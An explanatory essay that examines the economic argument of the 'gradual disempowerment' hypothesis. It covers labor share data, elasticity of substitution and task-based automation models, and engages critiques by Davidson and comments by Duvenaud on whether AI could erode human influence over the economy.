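# Gradual disempowerment and the economics of automation: what each says about human influence over an AI economy

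## What is the labor share, and why might AI lower it?

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI systems replace them in each, without any AI seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) developed the idea. Its economic part starts from the labor share, which economists have long measured and debated. The labor share is the fraction of national income that goes to people for their work. The rest, the capital share, goes to the owners of machines, buildings, land, software and other assets. If AI takes over more of the work, more of the income may go to whoever owns the AI. Whether that happens, and whether workers end up poorer if it does, depends on how output, wages and capital are related.

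### Output, marginal product and the wage

Output is the value of everything an economy produces in a year, usually measured as gross domestic product (GDP). Every dollar of output is also somebody's income, so economists can divide the total by who received it. In the US in 2019, GDP was $21.5 trillion, and employees received $11.4 trillion of it, or 53%, in wages, salaries and benefits (Karabarbounis 2023, *Perspectives on the Labor Share*). The figure rises to about 62% if GDP is first reduced by taxes on production, such as sales taxes, and by the income of the self-employed, which mixes pay for their work with a return on their tools and vehicles.

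Wages tend toward the value of the marginal product of labor, which is the extra output that one more worker brings while everything else stays the same. Suppose a bakery has a fixed number of ovens. One baker makes 80 loaves a day, a second adds 55, a third adds 40 and a fourth adds 25, because the bakers increasingly wait for the same ovens. With four bakers, the marginal product is 25 loaves. If a loaf earns $4 after ingredients, the fourth baker brings in $100 a day, so the owner gains by hiring that baker at $90 and loses at $110. Competition between employers pushes the wage toward $100, and since the bakers are interchangeable, all four earn about that much. Together they make 200 loaves, worth $800. The bakers take home $400, a labor share of 50%, and the owner of the ovens keeps the other $400.

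In this example the labor share equals the output that one more worker adds (the marginal product, 25 loaves) divided by the average output per worker (the average product, 50 loaves). So in a competitive economy, AI lowers the labor share whenever it raises the average product by a larger percentage than the marginal product.

A simple identity connects the share to the average wage, and it holds by definition, with or without competition:

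wage = labor share × output ÷ workers

If every bakery now gets a machine that doubles output, four bakers produce 400 loaves worth $1,600. If the fourth baker adds 30 of those loaves, the wage rises to $120 while the labor share drops to 30% (0.30 × $1,600 ÷ 4 = $120). If the fourth baker adds only 15, the share drops to 15% and the wage to $60. Because output per worker has doubled, wages rise as long as the labor share stays above half its old value. We therefore can't tell from a falling labor share whether wages rose or fell unless we also know how output changed.

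Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, go further and argue that a falling labor share has usually helped workers. They estimate that it accounted for about 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, because the automation that lowered the share raised output by more than enough to compensate. I would not put much weight on this estimate, because its formula contains the logarithm of capital per hour worked, which makes the result depend on the units. Measuring capital in thousands of dollars instead of dollars can turn the wage gain into a loss. They also assume competitive markets, and note that a fall caused by firms gaining market power would lower wages directly.

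### When capital replaces labor and when it needs it

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input replaces another. For capital and labor, it is the percentage by which firms raise the ratio of capital to labor when labor becomes 1% more expensive relative to capital.

Trucks and drivers are complements, with an elasticity below one. A haulage firm with ten drivers gains little from an eleventh truck. If trucks become plentiful, the spare ones earn almost nothing, and the drivers' share of the income rises because drivers are now the scarce input. Supermarket cashiers and self-service checkouts are substitutes, with an elasticity above one. When the machines get cheaper, shops install enough of them to raise total spending on machines, and the cashiers' share of the income falls.

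The table shows the arithmetic for an economy that starts with a labor share of 60% and then doubles its capital per worker.

| Elasticity of substitution | Wage relative to the cost of capital | New labor share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | rises 4-fold | 75% |
| 1 | rises 2-fold | 60% |
| 2 (substitutes) | rises 1.4-fold | about 51% |

Wages rise in all three rows because extra capital makes each worker more productive in this kind of model, and only the division of income differs. If capital per worker grows without limit, the labor share approaches 100% when the elasticity is below one and zero when it is above one.

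The elasticity for a whole economy can be higher than that of any firm in it. Karabarbounis imagines an industry with two firms, one that uses only workers and one that uses only machines. Neither firm can substitute one for the other. But if the machines improve, customers move to the firm that uses them, and the industry's labor share falls just as it would if a single firm had replaced its workers with machines.

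Karabarbounis also gives a formula that helps to sort out the ways in which AI could matter. With competitive markets it reduces to:

labor share = 1 − α^σ × (A ÷ R)^(σ − 1)

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, A is the productivity of a unit of capital, R is the yearly cost of using that unit, and α is the weight of capital in production. If AI amounts to better or cheaper capital, A rises or R falls. The labor share then falls if σ is above one and rises if σ is below one. If AI instead lets machines do jobs that only people could do before, the effect resembles a rise in α, which lowers the labor share whatever the value of σ. Economists study this case with task-based models, which divide production into tasks that people or machines can do. Neither the wage nor the productivity of workers appears in the formula, so an AI that only made each hour of human work more productive would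 not change the labor share, as long as the cost of capital stayed the same.

Market power could also lower the labor share. If a few firms can charge well above their costs, they keep part of the income as profit, which common statistics count as capital income.

So a lot depends on σ, and economists disagree about its value. Autor and Kausik cite studies with values from 0.5 to 1.5, and they estimate 0.92 for the United States. In earlier work, Karabarbounis and Neiman estimated 1.25, which *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share* (Grossman and Oberfield, 2022) describes as very much at odds with most other estimates. It isn't clear that any of these numbers applies to advanced AI, because they come from decades when capital mostly meant buildings, vehicles, equipment and ordinary software.

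### The record

In 1939 John Maynard Keynes noticed that the labor share in Britain and the United States had barely moved since the 1910s, and called this "a bit of a miracle". Nicholas Kaldor later made the stable share one of his "stylized facts", the regularities that a model of economic growth ought to reproduce. Robert Solow suspected in 1958 that the stability might be an optical illusion.

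The labor share in the United States has clearly fallen since about 2000. The official series covers businesses outside farming, which produce about 76% of GDP. Grossman and Oberfield describe this series as stable or gently declining for decades before dropping sharply after 2000. In *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, Phillips (2026) reports that the share peaked at 66.2% at the end of 1960 and has usually been between 54% and 57% since 2010. The latest figure, for the third quarter of 2026, is 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, December 8, 2026).

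Over the year to that quarter, hourly pay still rose 0.7% after inflation, while output per hour rose 2.4%. Rising prices contributed a lot to the recent fall in the labor share, which equals the labor cost of a unit of output divided by its price. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics release of August 2026, which covers the year to the second quarter, the labor cost of a unit of business output rose 1.4% and its price rose 4.7%. The difference went to profits and other non-labor income. These figures don't show whether AI contributed to the fall.

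News reports at the end of 2026 gave a lower number, 49.6%. This figure, from the Commerce Department, is employees' pay and benefits divided by the income of the whole economy. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) adds that 2026 could become the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half, and International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that corporate profits reached a record share. The level is misleading because this ratio counts everything self-employed people earn as capital income, which Karabarbounis considers the least satisfactory way to handle those earnings. The official series instead assumes that the self-employed earn the same hourly pay as employees. The change over time is more informative than the level, and a nearly identical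 ratio was about 53% in 2019.

The labor share has also fallen outside the United States. Karabarbounis finds long-run declines in 13 of the 16 largest economies, all except Brazil, Russia and the United Kingdom. Across 57 countries with 85% of world GDP, the average decline between 1995 and 2019, weighted by the size of each economy, was 2.6 percentage points. UN News' *Tech progress, automation, AI, cut workers' share of wealth* (2024) reports that the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, also found a falling global share and warned that generative AI could push pay down further. But the pattern depends on the data and the period. In the eleven industrialized countries that Autor and Kausik compare with the United States, the share rose slightly on average between 1995 and 2021.

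Some of the disagreement comes from definitions, which Grossman and Oberfield go through one by one:

- Software and computers wear out or become obsolete quickly. If one subtracts this depreciation from income, the US labor share in recent years lies within its historical range.
- US statisticians now count spending on software and other intellectual property as investment, which enlarges measured income and so shrinks labor's fraction of it. Under the old rules, too, the recent share is low but within the range of the past century.
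- The official method for estimating the pay of the self-employed may account for about a third of the apparent decline.
- Owner-occupied housing counts as capital income, although most of the benefit goes to households that live from work.

The reviews that made these adjustments predate the lows of 2026. The adjustments shrink the decline, but Grossman and Oberfield find fair agreement that the US labor share, however it is defined, is well below its level in the 1970s and 1980s.

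There is much less agreement about the cause. The candidates include cheaper equipment, automation, global trade, weaker unions, an aging workforce and the growth of very large firms that employ few people relative to their sales. Grossman and Oberfield conclude that the published explanations together account for the decline "many times over". This is partly because several of them probably describe the same underlying change, and partly because many studies compare industries or regions with each other, which cannot capture adjustments that affect all of them at once, such as a change in the general level of wages. Karabarbounis thinks technology is the most plausible root cause, but acknowledges that this is not necessarily the dominant view. The share fell in 16 of 20 US industries between 1987 and 2021, and almost all of the total decline came from changes within industries, so a shift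 toward industries that employ few people cannot explain it. I find the case for technology reasonable, but most of that technology predates generative AI.

### How stable was it?

Kulveit and colleagues write that the labor share of US GDP has stayed "remarkably stable at around 60% for over a century", citing Kaldor and the Penn World Table, an international database of national accounts. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis publishes the US series from that database on FRED as *Share of Labour Compensation in GDP at Current National Prices*. The series begins only in 1950, when the labor share was 62.8%. The share peaked at 64.9% in 1970 and was still 64.0% in 2001, but by 2023 it had fallen to 56.8%, the lowest value in the series.

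"Around 60%" describes the labor share well for the second half of the twentieth century, but poorly for the period since. The evidence for the years before 1950 is thin. Karabarbounis builds six measures that go back to 1929. Between 1929 and 1945 they differ even in direction, with one rising by 3.8 percentage points per decade and another falling by 3.9. All six decline from 1946 to 2022, typically by about 7 points.

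A weaker version of the claim is still true. Work continued to bring in more than half of US income, on most measures, through electrification, mass production and computers, while output per worker grew many times over. That is probably enough for Kulveit and colleagues' argument, since they use the figure to show that the economy has so far depended on people to produce things. But the labor share was already falling slowly before AI could have affected it much, so a further fall would not by itself show that the process they fear has begun.

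### Income or influence

Economists mostly study the labor share as a matter of income. They use it to learn how production works, forecast tax revenue, and roughly gauge inequality. On this view, a falling share is much less worrying if wages rise or if taxes and transfers make up the difference.

For Kulveit and colleagues, replacing lost wages with government payments would not preserve people's influence over the economy. Consumers can steer production because they have money to spend, and most of them have money because they can do useful work. Workers can also strike, or refuse to join an industry they think harmful. Two countries could have the same household incomes, with people earning the money in one and receiving it in the other from a government that taxes AI companies. Statistics on living standards might not distinguish the two, but in the second country, stopping the payments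 would not reduce output. Autor and Kausik touch on this worry, noting that mineral-rich states with low labor shares often have poor records of democratic freedom, though Norway is a counterexample. It remains an open question whether people could keep their influence over the economy by some other means once it no longer needs their work.

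## What does gradual disempowerment claim about the economy?

The economy serves people largely because it cannot run without them, and AI could end that dependence. This is the core of the economic argument that Kulveit and colleagues published in January 2025. In a shorter version for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish explicit control, such as voting or choosing what to buy, from a more implicit protection. Institutions that need people's participation have to serve their interests to some degree, or they stop working. The authors argue in continuous prose, but the economic part comes down to five steps:

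1. The economy serves people because they supply most of its labor and most of its demand.
2. AI becomes able to replace human thinking in nearly all work.
3. Wages fall, and household buying power falls with them.
4. Decisions on hiring, investment and purchasing pass from people to AI systems.
5. Production turns away from what people want.

A carmaker illustrates the first step. It needs workers to build its cars and households to buy them, so it has reason to pay enough to attract workers and to build cars people like, whether or not its owners care about anyone's welfare.

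Earlier machines also replaced workers, but mostly in physical or routine tasks, and many people moved into jobs that required more thinking. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that option by competing for those jobs too. Economists often suspect that arguments like this rest on the lump of labor fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy has a fixed number of jobs. In an interview with the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, coauthor David Duvenaud accepts that there is always more valuable work to do, but he expects employers to give the new work to machines as well, because people will be less reliable and more trouble to employ.

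It is less clear that wages would then fall. Autor and Kausik estimate that further automation would raise average US wages while lowering the labor share, although this estimate has the same weakness as their estimate for past wages. If something similar held for advanced AI, household buying power would grow, but more slowly than the economy. Much of the argument could still hold, because households' influence over production depends on their share of total spending. The paper's one chart shows a more drastic outcome, in which the labor share collapses, and *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* traces it to one of several scenarios by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh.

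Decisions could pass to AI without anyone choosing to hand them over. A purchasing manager might at first read every recommendation from an AI system, then only those for expensive purchases, and finally just approve a monthly total. Investment funds, personnel departments and households could gradually reduce their oversight in the same way.

In the last step, firms run by AI would buy chips, electricity and data centers from one another. If these purchases grew much faster than purchases for people, a shrinking share of production would depend on what people want. Production would shift away from human wants only if people didn't eventually benefit from it. A data center built this year may provide medical advice or films next year, so heavy investment alone would not show such a shift.

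### Four pressures to adopt AI

Kulveit and colleagues name four reasons why firms would replace people even if nobody wanted the overall result.

Competition is the most familiar pressure to replace people. A firm that has people check every decision will be slower and more expensive than a rival that doesn't, and it will lose customers. Duvenaud thinks this would happen even in a society that loved people and preferred to keep them in charge. For example, once machines perform surgery more safely than people do, a hospital that insists on a human surgeon will look irresponsible.

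AI also scales more easily than human skill. Training a doctor takes many years, and each new doctor needs the same training. Once developers have trained an AI system, they can run as many copies as their compute allows. A firm that finds AI adequate for one job can therefore use it for ten thousand such jobs almost at once.

Gaps in regulation give employers a further reason to choose AI over workers. Employers have to pay payroll taxes and follow rules on minimum wages, safety and working hours, and few of these have an equivalent for AI. If a worker and an AI system would each cost $30 an hour before tax, a 10% payroll tax on the worker is enough to make an employer choose the AI, even though it does the job no better.

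Finally, people may invest less in human skills because they expect AI to make those skills worthless. Students may skip long training, employers may cut apprenticeships, and investors, as Duvenaud puts it, may ask why they should fund human capital that will bring lower returns than machines. Fewer people then have the skills, which makes AI the better option sooner. This can begin before AI is good enough to do the work, because it depends only on what people expect.

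### Losing wages and losing decisions

Falling wages (step 3) and the transfer of decisions (step 4) can each happen without the other, though the same AI systems could cause both.

On a fully automated farm, nobody earns a wage, but the family that owns it still decides what to grow and how to spend the income. A whole country could work like this if people owned and directed the machines. In another country, nurses and electricians might remain scarce and earn more every year, while AI systems manage their pension funds, choose their employers' suppliers and do their shopping. Despite rising wages, people there would make few of the decisions that determine what the economy produces.

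Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies the economic and political effects of AI, bases much of his criticism on this gap. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* he points out that if people stop earning wages and AIs don't earn any, all income is capital income, and it goes to the human owners of capital. These may be a small fraction of humanity, so he expects economic power to become much more concentrated. To get from there to the disempowerment of everyone, he thinks the argument needs one of two further premises:

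- AI systems acquire property rights, earn wages and keep the money.
- AI systems make more and more decisions about production and consumption on people's behalf, but fail to represent their interests.

Davidson doubts that competition would make the first premise true. An owner who lets AI systems make as much money as possible, without checking on them, can compete well and still own the proceeds. The other premise is closer to what the paper describes, but it requires more than delegation. A household whose AI does the shopping loses little influence if the AI buys what the household would have wanted. In a comment on Davidson's post, Kulveit replied that an institution can collect income in people's name while they have very little say in how it is used.

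### What economists already model

| Step | Place in economics |
|---|---|
| 1. People supply most labor and demand | National accounts measure both |
| 2. AI can do nearly all thinking work | Some models start from this assumption |
| 3. Wages and household buying power fall | Modeled in detail, with results that depend on the assumptions |
| 4. Decisions pass to AI | Mostly absent from models of automation |
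| 5. Production turns away from human wants | Additional |

Economists have modeled the effect on wages and incomes most thoroughly. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) draws on two examples, the task-based model of Acemoglu and Restrepo and the work of Moll, Rachel and Restrepo. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo connect automation to personal wealth through a generalized version of Thomas Piketty's gap between the return on capital and the economy's growth rate. Economists have also considered the extreme case in which labor contributes nothing. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* lists perfect substitution between capital and labor as one way the labor share could fall to roughly zero instead of, say, from 60% to 30%.

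Economists have long studied delegation too, for example in principal-agent theory, which covers managers who run a company for their own benefit at the shareholders' expense. But in the usual models of automation, households decide how much to save and what to buy, and it makes no difference whether a person or a machine carries out the decision. Households invest whatever they don't consume so that they can consume more later. Production can't stop serving human wants in these models because only households have preferences.

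### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more severe outcome. In the milder one, relative disempowerment, people stay rich in absolute terms but direct a shrinking part of the economy. For example, if output grows from 100 to 1,000 and the part that people receive and control grows from 90 to 180, they can buy twice as much as before, but their share drops from 90% to 18%. Shops would still stock what people like, but people would have far less say over which technologies firms develop or where the next power stations go.

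Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI and economic growth, doubts that this has to be bad. In a comment on the online announcement by Kulveit and colleagues, he noted that groups often lose relative power as an economy grows. The aristocracy did during the Industrial Revolution, and few people consider that a misfortune. Duvenaud uses the same example as a warning. English aristocrats owned the land, had political connections and could see what was happening, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth, and he believes they ended up slightly poorer even in absolute terms. Unlike in gradual disempowerment, though, the influence they lost passed to other people.

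In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet even their basic needs through the economy. Cheap AI labor alone wouldn't cause this, because it makes most things cheaper. Duvenaud expects that people could at first live in luxury, perhaps for a long time, while services improve and prices fall. He thinks the danger comes later, when the machine economy has doubled so many times that some basic resource, such as land or power, becomes scarce. Households then have to bid against AI firms for it. If an acre earns more as part of a data center than as part of a wheat farm, it goes to the data center, and food becomes more expensive.

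People can lose this contest even while their incomes rise. A household that earns $60,000 might spend $18,000 on food, housing and energy, leaving $42,000 for everything else. If its income doubles to $120,000 but the price of these necessities rises fivefold, they cost $90,000 and leave only $30,000. If the price rises sevenfold, they cost $126,000, which is more than the household earns. Films and software may have become almost free by then, but they can't replace food, housing or energy.

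People who own land would gain from such a price rise, so the mechanism mainly threatens those who own little. Duvenaud argues that owners aren't safe either, because land and property taxes already push some older people out of houses larger than they need, and could also push people off land that machines would use more productively. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that people would surely secure part of the Earth by agreement, since the rest of the solar system offers AI far more room. Duvenaud answered that someone would need the authority to make that promise on behalf of everyone. Without it, whoever is expanding next to the last land people hold has a strong incentive to take it.

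The argument is least developed on why people could not go on collecting a small rent forever. Duvenaud admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for this, and claims only that people would be very vulnerable.

### A structural risk

Researchers often divide the risks of AI into accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, in which somebody uses it to do harm. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) added a structural perspective, which looks at harm that comes from incentives and institutions. They suggest asking whether the risk would shrink if one person or firm behaved differently. If an engineer's carelessness causes a crash, for example, more care would prevent it. In other cases, the risk would stay about the same. They compare these cases to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

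The four pressures fit this description well. If a single firm refuses to replace its workers, it loses business to firms that replace theirs, and the economy ends up about as automated as it would have been anyway. Zwetsloot and Dafoe already listed labor displacement among their examples, along with monopolistic markets and the erosion of privacy.

Davidson questions whether the risk is purely structural. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that the most convincing versions of it either depend on misaligned AI (AI that does not pursue the goals its users intend) or leave power with a small group of people. He can imagine everyone losing influence even if researchers solve the technical problem of alignment, but guesses that this is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. Kulveit replied that this depends on what alignment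 means. If it means roughly that an AI does what its developer wants and approves, he thinks gradual disempowerment can happen without misalignment and without a small group ending up in charge. If it means that AI carries out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, he agrees the problem largely disappears.

### Is it new?

One could object that the economic part only repackages known economics. Economists have studied automation and the labor share for decades, and the scenario in the paper's chart comes from two of them. Davidson makes a related objection about AI risk. He considers gradual disempowerment a useful lens on misalignment and the concentration of power, but not an important "sui generis" risk. He makes a partial exception for a scenario in which AI is somewhat misaligned but does not seek power, which he finds distinct and worth some consideration.

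Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, concedes part of this. He says the argument describes "business as usual" in a sense, because economic, cultural and geopolitical forces already push societies toward outcomes that nobody would endorse. His example is clickbait, which viewers regret watching and producers know is poor, although neither can change the market alone. The difference with AI, he thinks, is that it would strengthen these forces while removing a safeguard, the need for people's work.

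Kulveit and colleagues expect losses of influence in the economy, culture and the state to reinforce each other, so they also don't offer the economic part as a complete argument. Kulveit used this point against Davidson's suggestion that people could live on investments or on taxes paid by AI. Both depend on a state that enforces property rights and collects the taxes, so people without wages would rely on the state more than they do now. Davidson asked why they would rely on it more, given that property already depends entirely on the state. Another participant answered that people who lose their savings can still work, whereas a pensioner who loses a pension may starve.

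## How does automating tasks change wages?

Automation raises output and takes work away from people, so it can raise or lower wages. Kulveit and colleagues expect wages to fall in the end. In economists' models, the outcome depends mostly on how much money the machines save and how much capital people build afterwards, but also on whether new work appears for displaced workers.

### Who does which task

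A task-based model divides work into tasks that people or machines can do. To make a loan, for example, a bank has to find a customer, check the customer's finances, draw up a contract and collect the payments. In 1998, Joseph Zeira built a growth model in which machines can replace people in such tasks. Most economists now start from the version in *The Race Between Machine and Man*, a 2016 working paper by Acemoglu and Restrepo that was published in final form in 2018 and includes Zeira's model as a special case.

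Some tasks only people can do, because no suitable machine exists. For every other task, firms choose whichever is cheaper:

cost of one unit of a task = the smaller of R and W ÷ γ

Here R is the cost of the machine time needed for one unit, W is the hourly wage, and γ is the number of units a worker completes in an hour. A clerk who earns $30 an hour and checks ten loan applications in that time costs $3 per application. If software can do the same work for $2 per application, the employer will replace the clerk with it, even if it is slower. If the software costs $4 per application, the clerk keeps the job and the software has no effect on wages.

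In a model with two inputs, labor and capital, and constant returns to scale (doubling both inputs doubles output), automating a task can lower wages because it leaves people with fewer tasks. Better machines for tasks that are already automated, however, always raise wages in this model.

Acemoglu and Restrepo separate three effects:

- **Displacement.** Workers who lose a task crowd into the remaining ones, where each extra worker adds less. This lowers wages.
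- **Productivity.** The machine does the task more cheaply, so the economy produces more and needs more of the tasks that people still do. This raises wages.
- **New tasks.** Technology also creates work in which people have the advantage. Railways replaced stagecoaches, but they needed conductors, repairmen and office staff. This raises both wages and the labor share.

### An economy with ten tasks

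Suppose an economy has 60 workers and 80 machines, and its output depends on ten equally important tasks. People do six of them, with 10 workers on each, and machines do four, with 20 machines on each. Every worker and every machine produces one unit of its task per year. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is one, which means that each task receives a tenth of all spending whatever it costs. Output is then the geometric mean of the ten quantities:

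output = 10^0.6 × 20^0.4 = 13.2

Workers do six of the ten tasks, so the labor share is 60%. Each worker earns 0.6 × 13.2 ÷ 60 = 0.132, and each machine costs half as much, at 0.4 × 13.2 ÷ 80 = 0.066.

Now engineers find a way for machines to do one of the six human tasks. The workers spread over five tasks, 12 on each, and so do the machines, 16 on each:

output = 12^0.5 × 16^0.5 = 13.9

Output has risen by 5%, but workers now receive 50% of it instead of 60%. The wage therefore falls by 12.5%, since 1.05 × 0.5 ÷ 0.6 = 0.875. Machine owners earn 31% more per machine.

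That high return gives people a reason to build more machines, and each additional machine lowers the return on all of them. The return falls back to 0.066 when the economy has about 138 machines. By then output is 18.2 and the wage is 0.5 × 18.2 ÷ 60 = 0.152, which is 15% above its starting level.

| | Start | One task automated, same machines | One task automated, more machines |
|---|---|---|---|
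| Tasks done by people | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Machines | 80 | 80 | 138 |
| Output | 13.2 | 13.9 | 18.2 |
| Yearly earnings of a machine | 0.066 | 0.087 | 0.066 |
| Wage | 0.132 | 0.115 | 0.152 |
| Labor share | 60% | 50% | 50% |

The labor share falls by ten percentage points whether wages fall by 12.5% or rise by 15%. The example leaves out how long the machines take to build, and workers could earn the lower wage for years before wages rise.

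### So-so automation

The 50% saving in this example is large. Acemoglu and Restrepo call automation "so-so" when, as Autor and Kausik summarize it, it displaces workers across many tasks while hardly improving productivity. An example would be a supermarket replacing its cashiers with checkout machines that cost almost as much.

Machines are cheaper when there are more of them, so the next table starts with 60, 80 or 400 machines to vary the saving.

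| Machine cost as a fraction of labor cost | Output, same machines | Wage, same machines | Wage, more machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | +2% | −15% | +8% |
| Half | +5% | −12.5% | +15% |
| A tenth | +23% | +3% | +58% |

The labor share drops to 50% in every row. If nobody builds more machines, the wage rises only when the machine does the task for less than about 13% of what labor cost. So a machine that is slightly cheaper than labor is worse for workers than one that is far cheaper, at least as long as they can move to other tasks. Autor and Kausik prove a related general result. In a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, the labor share that gives the highest wage depends only on the amount of capital per worker.

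Firms can also automate when society gains nothing from it. If taxes or other frictions push the wage above what workers could produce elsewhere, replacing them saves the employer more than it saves the economy, and the economy may even lose. Acemoglu and Restrepo show that firms then automate too much. This supports Kulveit and colleagues' point about payroll taxes and labor rules.

The saving from automating a task may start small and become large. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), firms switch a task to machines when a machine costs the same as a worker, so the switch itself doesn't raise productivity. Productivity rises later, because machines improve faster than people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the productivity of capital in a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labor. With this gap alone, a machine that starts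 out as expensive as a worker would cost half as much as the worker after about 23 years. They also calculate that 87% of US business productivity growth from 1950 to 2023 would not have happened if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950. The exact percentage deserves some caution, because they had to ask ChatGPT which tasks firms automated in which year, a measurement they call "heroic".

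AI may not follow this gradual pattern. If a new model can suddenly do a task that no machine could do before, it may be far cheaper than people from the first day, as in the ten-task example. That would make the productivity effect larger and the displacement more abrupt.

### When must average wages rise?

In the ten-task economy, workers came out ahead because capital expanded until its return fell back to its old level. Francesco Caselli and Alan Manning showed in 2019 that this result is very general. Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019) traces a simpler version to a 1965 book by Herbert Simon, who had started by wondering why horses were permanently replaced.

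The proof needs only some accounting. With constant returns and competition, all output goes to workers and to the owners of capital. A technology that produces more from the same inputs must therefore raise the pay of at least one of them. As Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, write it, for small changes:

productivity gain = labor share × wage growth + capital share × growth in the cost of capital

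If the cost of capital does not change, the last term is zero and the whole gain goes to wages. Put exactly, any improvement in technology must raise the average wage in the long run under these conditions:

1. Production has constant returns to scale in labor and capital.
2. Markets are competitive.
3. The supply of capital is perfectly elastic, meaning that people keep investing until the return is back where it was.
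4. Investment goods, such as machines, do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods.

The third and fourth conditions together keep the yearly cost of using a machine from rising. Caselli and Manning consider the fourth well supported because the relative price of investment goods has been falling. Their theorem is about the average wage, so some groups of workers could still lose. But they think new technology is unlikely to lower the wages of all workers.

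Moll and colleagues reject the third condition. In the standard model, one representative household saves more whenever the return on capital exceeds its impatience, so the return can't stay high. In their model, families sometimes lose or use up their fortunes and start again with only their wages. If the economy uses more capital, the return then has to be permanently higher for people to accumulate it. They simulate automation that raised the US capital share from 34.5% to 43% between 1980 and 2014 and cut the cost of the automated tasks by 30%. Output rises by 11% and the return on wealth rises from 6.5% to 7.2%, but the average wage ends up 1% lower, whereas the same automation raises it in the standard model.

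A modest increase in the cost of capital can erase the wage gain from automation. In the ten-task economy, the 15% gain disappears if the yearly cost of a machine settles 15% above its old level. A higher saving rate does not always help workers quickly. In Acemoglu's (2024) model, where firms choose their technology, it can lower wages at first and slow their later growth, although wages keep rising in the long run.

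Advanced AI could break each of the four conditions. Chips and power stations might stay expensive if demand for them grows faster than firms can expand supply, which would violate the fourth. If AI also needs land or minerals in fixed supply, doubling labor and capital no longer doubles output, and the owners of those resources collect part of the gain. Simon avoided this problem by assuming labor was the only input in fixed supply. Competition would fail if a few AI developers could charge far more than their costs.

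Failure of the third condition is the most serious. In the example, the return on extra machines keeps falling because the workers they depend on become relatively scarce. If machines could do all ten tasks, people could keep building them without the return ever falling back to its old level. The theorem is therefore good evidence against the fear that ordinary automation makes workers poorer on average, but it provides little evidence about an economy in which AI can do everything.

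### Will there be new tasks for people?

So far the ten-task economy has only lost human tasks. Suppose that, after the automation and with 80 machines, a new task replaces one of the five that machines do. Only people can do it, and a worker produces three units of it a year. People again do six tasks, with 10 workers on each:

output = 10^0.5 × 30^0.1 × 20^0.4 = 14.7

The labor share returns to 60%, and the wage is 12% higher than before the automation, even though nobody has built another machine.

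Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that this could go on indefinitely. When machines take over many tasks, human work becomes cheaper relative to its output. Researchers then gain less from automating further tasks and more from inventing new ones for people. If this incentive is strong enough, the labor share recovers after a burst of automation. If automation becomes permanently easier, the labor share settles at a lower level. If machines become cheap enough relative to wages, all tasks end up automated, an outcome they compare to what happened to horses.

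They think people, unlike horses, have a comparative advantage in new and more complex tasks. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this advantage will last. They point out that calculators took over arithmetic but somebody still had to know what to calculate and why, whereas AI systems can increasingly do that too. The chart in their paper shows that if the fraction of tasks left to people shrinks to zero, wages grow for a while, as the productivity effect dominates, and then collapse before the last task is automated.

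In *Growth, automation, and the long-run share of labor* (2021), the economists Ray and Mookherjee object that Acemoglu and Restrepo let technical progress enlarge only what people can do, which builds people's advantage in new work into the model. Ray and Mookherjee give innovators equal opportunities to improve people, robots and other machines. People can accumulate machines without limit but cannot multiply themselves, so innovation never favors human work enough to keep the labor share from tending to zero. This result requires, among other things, that robots can produce more robots and that consumers do not increasingly prefer goods made by people. Wages can still grow forever in the model if people stay productive enough in some essential occupations. The disappearance of new human tasks would therefore be enough to erode the labor share, but not enough by itself to make wages collapse.

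### What the record of new work shows

The best evidence comes from the lists of job titles that the US Census Bureau uses to classify what people write on their forms. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) compared successive editions of these lists, which contain about 30,000 titles, to find when each title first appeared. "Technician, fingernail" entered in 2000 and "Solar photovoltaic electrician" in 2018. They estimate that most current employment is in specialties introduced after 1940. The 2022 working-paper version put the share at about 60% in 2018. Acemoglu and Restrepo had earlier found a similar pattern, attributing about half of the 17.5% growth in US employment between 1980 and 2007 to the faster growth of occupations with new titles.

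Autor and colleagues also matched the text of US patents to occupations. They counted a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks that workers perform, and as augmentation if it resembled what an occupation produces. A patent for a method of strengthening fingernails, for example, augments the work of nail technicians. Augmentation led to new job titles and more employment, while automation reduced employment and created no new titles. To check that the patents caused these changes, they used breakthrough inventions from two decades earlier to predict the later patents, and the results held. New work also appeared more slowly where demand fell, as in occupations hit by competition from Chinese imports.

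New work therefore comes from other inventions and from growing demand. It does not automatically follow from automation, though people who point to history sometimes assume it does. In *New Frontiers*, the job losses from automation also appear to have grown since 1980, with no matching increase in the gains from augmentation, but Autor and colleagues warn that their measures are too rough to settle this. Before 1980, much of the new work was in middle-paid factory and office jobs. Since then, it has mostly been in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, low-paid services.

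New job titles also differ from the new tasks in the model, because many of them describe an old activity that has grown or become more specialized, such as nail care. Jones and Tonetti leave out new tasks altogether. They treat tilling the soil as one task that farmers did by hand, then with an ox and a plow, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. On this view, inventions bring new procedures for old tasks, and either people or machines may be the cheaper way to carry them out.

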